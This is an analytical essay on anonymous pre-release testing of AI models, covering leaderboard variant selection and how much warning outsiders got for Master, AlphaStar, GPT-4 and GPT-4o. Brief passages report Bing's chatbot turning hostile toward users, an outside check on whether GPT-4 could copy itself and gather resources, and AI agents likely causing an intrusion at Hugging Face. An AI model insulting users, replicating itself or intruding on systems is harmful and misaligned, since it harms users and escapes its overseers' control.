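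LMArena's answer, that published scores belong to released models, missed the main objection. Willison was disappointed that it "skips over the point" that a developer could submit dozens of models, release the winner and leave the other scores unpublished. The developer would still have chosen the released model for its high score. The ranked version of Maverick had also differed from the released one only weeks earlier.

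LMArena had a stronger argument about fresh votes. According to The Decoder, LMArena particularly disputed the claim that submitting several variants automatically gives a developer an advantage. If 27 identical models each receive 2,000 votes, the best score will be about 16 points too high on average. Another 2,000 votes on the winner would cut this average error to about eight points if LMArena combined them with the old votes, and would eliminate it if LMArena used only the new ones. But launch announcements and news reports use the first score, and fresh votes don't remove an advantage that comes from tuning a model to voters' tastes.

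A model would carry the provisional label until it had received 2,000 votes after its release, but only if its developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. By the study's count, the rule would have covered Meta's 27 variants on the main leaderboard but not Google's 10.

The critics had an interest in the dispute too, since eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere or its research arm, and Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard. The team began the study after noticing one of those models appeared in fewer battles than its competitors. Cohere then promoted the findings on its own website, saying that private testing gave some models "an unfair edge". The authors disclosed their submissions, and anyone can check the argument about picking the best score. The count of variants is harder to check because nobody can collect the battles of early 2025 again.

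By 2026 Arena had more detailed rules, but a developer could still keep a code-named model's score private by never releasing the model. Arena still has its 2025 reply online, in which it promises to let all developers test several variants.

A code-named model receives at least 1,000 votes unless its developer withdraws it. After 1,000 votes, the random error in a model's score has a standard deviation of about 11 points. The highest-scoring of 27 identical models would then score about 22 points above its true level, which could mislead the developer as well as the public. The platform's named route at least addresses the Maverick problem, since it commits the developer to releasing the tested model.

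### What can outsiders still learn from the tests?

Outsiders don't see the versions that perform poorly. A company that matches its best competitor with its first model is in a different position from one that needs 27 tries, but the leaderboard can show the same score for both. A weak version would also be useful evidence that a company's next model was in trouble, but when the developer withdraws it, the public is left with only a code name and perhaps some screenshots.

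Published scores can make progress look faster than it is. In November 2024, a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model on the 20th and another Google model on the 21st. Singh and colleagues thought it unlikely that a company could reach the top twice in a week without testing several variants at once. Someone who followed only the top position would have seen three advances in a week, but both companies might have been choosing among models they had already trained.

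Luck is mainly a reason to doubt small leads. If a developer tests 27 equally good variants, with 3,000 votes each, and picks the highest scorer, it gains about 13 points by luck. That could account for most of a 17-point lead but not a 100-point one, although voters' tastes could still produce a lead that large.

The code names are useful because people can count them without knowing any scores. A script that collects 150 battles a day has about a 78% chance each day of finding a model that appears in 1% of battles, and is almost certain to find one that appears in 5%. Someone running such a script in March 2025 would have seen a series of new models identified as Llama in their own replies, and could reasonably have concluded that Meta was close to a release.

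That signal can miss a launch or falsely suggest one. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 during the same three months, but the study found only three private variants from the company, including one on the image leaderboard. A developer can also test many variants without releasing any of them soon. Even when a burst of code names does precede a launch, it doesn't show how good the model will be. A company may test 27 versions because it has several excellent candidates, or because none of them is good enough yet.

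## How much warning did anonymous tests give?

Counting code names can suggest that a launch is near, but an observer also needs to know how near. Warning time is the interval between the moment when outsiders could justifiably conclude something about a system and the developer's announcement. A test can give no warning before the system appears in public, so the full delay has two parts:

delay = time inside the company before the test + time from the start of the test to the announcement

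The table gives the dates for four well-documented cases, with GPT-4's two appearances in Bing on separate lines. The attribution column lists the earliest known dated statement, so someone may have made the same guess earlier.

| Test | Existed inside the company | First public appearance | First correct public attribution | Confirmation | Technical account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Master | Not published | 29 December 2016 | 30 December 2016, as a suspicion | 4 January 2017 | October 2017 |
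| AlphaStar on the ladder | Not published; an earlier version beat a professional on 12 December 2018 | July 2019 | Developer named in advance on 10 July; players had found three accounts by 28 July | 30 October 2019 | 30 October 2019 |
| GPT-4 in Bing's Indian tests | August 2022 | 2022, exact date not published | June 2024, by a former OpenAI employee | June 2024 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4 in the new Bing | August 2022 | 7 February 2023 | Before 14 March 2023, exact date unknown | 14 March 2023 | March 2023 |
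| GPT-4o | Not published | About 28 April 2024 | 29 April 2024 | 13 May 2024 | August 2024 (system card) |

Developers differed greatly in what they explained about their systems. DeepMind published AlphaStar's methods and replays on the day it announced the results. It published Master's methods nine months after the games, in a paper mainly about its successor, AlphaGo Zero. In *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI withheld the model's size, its training method and the computing power used to train it, citing competition and safety. Outsiders who had waited for the announcement learned the model's name and test results, but little about how OpenAI had achieved them.

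### From first appearance to confirmation

Master played for six days before DeepMind confirmed its identity. GPT-4o was on Chatbot Arena for about 15 days before its launch, and the new Bing ran on GPT-4 for 35 days before Microsoft said so. For most of the stealth models of 2025 and 2026, the interval was between six days and about three weeks. These cases fit the idea that developers test anonymously late in development, days or weeks before an announcement.

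AlphaStar is an exception. DeepMind published its results 112 days after Blizzard's notice and at least 94 days after players had picked out the three accounts. DeepMind had no product to launch, and Blizzard had told players that the results would appear in a peer-reviewed paper, which takes time. Korzekwa's roughly correct estimate of AlphaStar's strength came out 43 days before that paper. This was a useful warning about capability, but it depended on a public notice, which most anonymous tests lack.

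The public had no such chance with AlphaStar's earlier matches against professionals. On 3 November 2018, at a convention for Blizzard's players, somebody asked Oriol Vinyals, who co-led the project, whether people could play against the program that day. He said it was "still a bit early in the research", according to Korzekwa's timeline. The program beat its first professional 39 days later, and DeepMind kept the result secret for another 43 days.

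A six-week delay can hide a large advance if a system is improving quickly. DeepMind trained AlphaStar for an extra week between its two secret matches. In DeepMind's internal games, the versions that later beat MaNa won 94% of the time against those that had beaten TLO, a lead of nearly 480 points under the Elo formula. The extra week clearly made a difference, though games between versions of one program tend to exaggerate improvement, as they may have done for Master.

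### GPT-4's seven months

GPT-4 is the only case in the table for which both parts of the delay are known. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the model finished training in August 2022. OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023, 195 to 225 days later, depending on the day in August. The new Bing made it available for the last 35 of those days, about a sixth of the total. Someone who identified GPT-4 on the day the new Bing launched would still have done so more than five months after training finished.

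The Indian tests started earlier, in 2022, so some people received answers from GPT-4 at least 73 days before OpenAI announced it, which is about a third of the whole delay. If Deepa Gupta's rude chatbot was also GPT-4, members of the public were already using the model 111 days before the announcement, about halfway through the delay. But an anonymous test can begin well before a launch and still give no warning. Ben Schmidt drew attention to Gupta's complaint only 22 days before GPT-4's release, when the new Bing was already famous.

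Some people outside OpenAI knew about GPT-4 much sooner. In August 2022, the company began recruiting outside experts to test it, and it eventually worked with more than 50, in fields including cybersecurity, chemistry and law. The Alignment Research Center, an outside group, made a preliminary assessment of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not yet. These testers had far better evidence about the model than Bing's users did, because they knew what they were testing and could choose their questions. But the public learned about their work only at the launch, so it gave no public warning either.

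Not everyone in OpenAI's leadership knew about the Indian tests. Madhyamam, summarising the *New Yorker* investigation of 2026, reported that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the tests. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI board member, learned of them informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman had not mentioned them. If that account is right, some Bing users in India were reading GPT-4's answers before one of OpenAI's own directors knew about the trial.

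OpenAI probably had a model as good as the released GPT-4 for less than seven months before launch. Developers first train a model to predict text, then fine-tune it to follow instructions and behave well. OpenAI wrote that it had been "iteratively improving" GPT-4 since August, so August probably marks the end of the first stage. The company tested the launch version internally on 10 March 2023, four days before the release.

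That later work made the model more reliable as well as safer. On OpenAI's internal tests, the launch version scored 19 percentage points higher than the company's latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding invented facts in general answers, and 29 points higher when it had to stick to a text it was given. OpenAI used data from earlier models, including ChatGPT, to achieve this. ChatGPT was not released until the end of November 2022, so at least some of the improvement may have come after that.

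Bing's users were also testing a slightly different model from the one released. Microsoft said it had customised GPT-4 for search, according to Virtualization Review's *GPT-4, Powering New Bing, 'Surpasses ChatGPT in Its Advanced Reasoning Capabilities'* (2023), so an observer could have judged Bing's answers accurately and still been wrong about what programmers would get in March.

The other developers have not published comparable dates, and GPT-4o and Master may have existed for less than seven months before anyone outside saw them. GPT-4's delay included months of safety testing, which a Go program does not need. A developer may also let the public try a new version within days of training it. xAI did nearly that with "sonic", releasing several new versions during the test.

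### Did anyone change a forecast?

If people learned something important from a test, their forecasts should have changed while it was running. Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, would be a good place to check for such changes because every price has a date. It is still an open question whether prices moved during these four tests, and by how much.

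Even a clear price movement would be hard to interpret. In April 2024 Chatbot Arena did not list unreleased models on its leaderboard. A trader betting on which company would lead the leaderboard at the end of a month could be certain that gpt2-chatbot was OpenAI's and the best model on the site, but still had to guess whether OpenAI would release it before the market closed. The price could have risen because of a rumour about the launch date, or because an employee was trading, even if nobody had learned anything from the model's answers.

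Some written forecasts survive. A forum member put probabilities on explanations for gpt2-chatbot, but only once, so they don't show whether the test changed that person's mind. For AlphaStar, Korzekwa surveyed friends, colleagues and members of an effective altruism group in early 2019, after the matches against TLO and MaNa became public, and asked whether they had expected a program this good by then. Of the 20 people who gave usable replies, eight had expected it around that time, seven later and one earlier, and four had no expectation. The average expectation, weighted by the respondents' expertise, was nine months later than the announcement.

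The group was small and unrepresentative. Five of the 20 had some connection with AI Impacts, the research organisation where Korzekwa worked, and all 20 were recalling their expectations after hearing the result. Most expected that within about two years a program could beat the best humans without the January advantages. Korzekwa warned that he had not worded the forecasting questions carefully enough to support strong conclusions. The survey came before the ladder test and was not repeated in the autumn, so it cannot show what people learned from the anonymous games.

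The ladder results surprised at least one specialist. Jon Dodge, an AI researcher at Oregon State University, told *Nature*, in an article reprinted in *Scientific American*, that he had not expected such a strong program so soon, "maybe not for another couple of years". By then the ladder test had been public knowledge for more than three months, and players had shared dozens of suspected replays. Dodge may have been describing what he thought before January, but his reaction suggests that evidence available to keen players does not necessarily reach researchers.

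### What could people have done with the warning?

The value of a warning depends on what people can change before the announcement. In the two weeks before GPT-4o's launch, a programmer could have postponed signing a contract for an older model, but the best reason to wait would have been the new model's lower price, which nobody could learn by testing gpt2-chatbot. A competitor could have moved its own launch by a few days, but two weeks was too short to train a better model. A government could have done even less, because writing a rule or hiring people to assess a model takes months.

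Go players had longer to prepare, though most of that time came after DeepMind confirmed Master's identity. According to the American Go E-Journal, 41 of Master's game records were already available online by 4 January 2017. Ke Jie had more than four months to study the games before he played AlphaGo in Wuzhen. He adopted some of its moves but still lost all three games.

Microsoft had the best opportunity to act on an early sign. In November 2022, 76 days before the new Bing launched, Gupta complained about a chatbot that became hostile in an argument. The new Bing did the same thing after its launch, and Microsoft limited how many exchanges people could have with it. According to Mollman, Microsoft search executive Jordi Ribas wrote that very long conversations could confuse the underlying model and lead to a tone the company had not intended. Microsoft could have introduced the limit before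 the launch if it had investigated Gupta's complaint and found the same cause.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told the journalist Kevin Roose in February that such behaviour would be "impossible to discover in the lab". That is a good argument for testing with the public, but users in India had already reported the behaviour, and Microsoft had overlooked their reports. To act on this warning, Microsoft only had to take a complaint about rudeness seriously, without recognising GPT-4 or measuring its ability.

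### Do the largest advances still appear anonymously?

Anonymous tests would give little warning if developers used them for routine updates and kept their most capable systems off public sites. Three leading models of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, would be good cases to check, but it is unclear whether any of them appeared under a false name before its announcement. Developers need not reveal their tests, so the lack of a well-known codename would be only weak evidence that a model was not tested anonymously.

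Developers may be more careful with their most capable models, because an anonymous public test gives strangers access to a system whose faults the developer may not yet understand. OpenAI found that an early version of GPT-4, without the safeguards it added later, posed greater risks than previous models in areas such as planning attacks and finding websites that sell illegal goods. A developer with similar worries about a new model might let selected experts test it first, then release it to a small group of named customers. Outsiders would then depend on leaks, evaluators' reports or the company's own statements.

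Testing by experts before release can inform the public earlier or later than an anonymous test, depending on when the experts may publish. If the experts who tested GPT-4 had been free to report in October 2022 that it was much better than any public model, people would have had about five months' warning. Their findings came out with the model instead, so they gave the public no warning.

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, disclosed an intrusion. On 20 July OpenAI found that AI agents it had been testing had likely caused it. In an ordinary anonymous test, the developer knows whose system is in public and outsiders have to work it out. The intrusion was an accident, not a disguised test, but it shows that a developer's announcement can come late because the developer does not yet know what its system has done.

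### An early sign, or only what developers choose to show?

People who value anonymous tests as an early sign can point to AlphaStar. An outsider used replays shared by players to publish a fair estimate of its strength six weeks before DeepMind did. For a chatbot, even two weeks of public use can reveal problems that a launch announcement would leave out, such as failures on ordinary tasks or repeated insults to users. This evidence is valuable even when the test gives little time to prepare, because the developer did not select it.

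The cases in the table don't strictly fit the sceptics' answer that anonymous tests show only what a developer is already prepared to release. DeepMind tested Master and AlphaStar without any plan to sell them. Microsoft's Indian trial used an early version of GPT-4 months before OpenAI was ready to release the model, and reportedly against OpenAI's advice. But the sceptics are right that a company chooses which system to expose and when, and GPT-4 shows how much it can keep back in the meantime.

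The company's choice makes the absence of a mystery model much less informative than its appearance. The new Bing, which ran on GPT-4, was public for about a sixth of the time between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. Suppose another developer follows the same pattern, and an observer who can spot every public test looks on one random day. If the developer has a finished but unannounced model, there is a five in six chance that the observer will see nothing. An observer who initially put the probability of such a model at 50% should lower it only to about 45% after finding no test.
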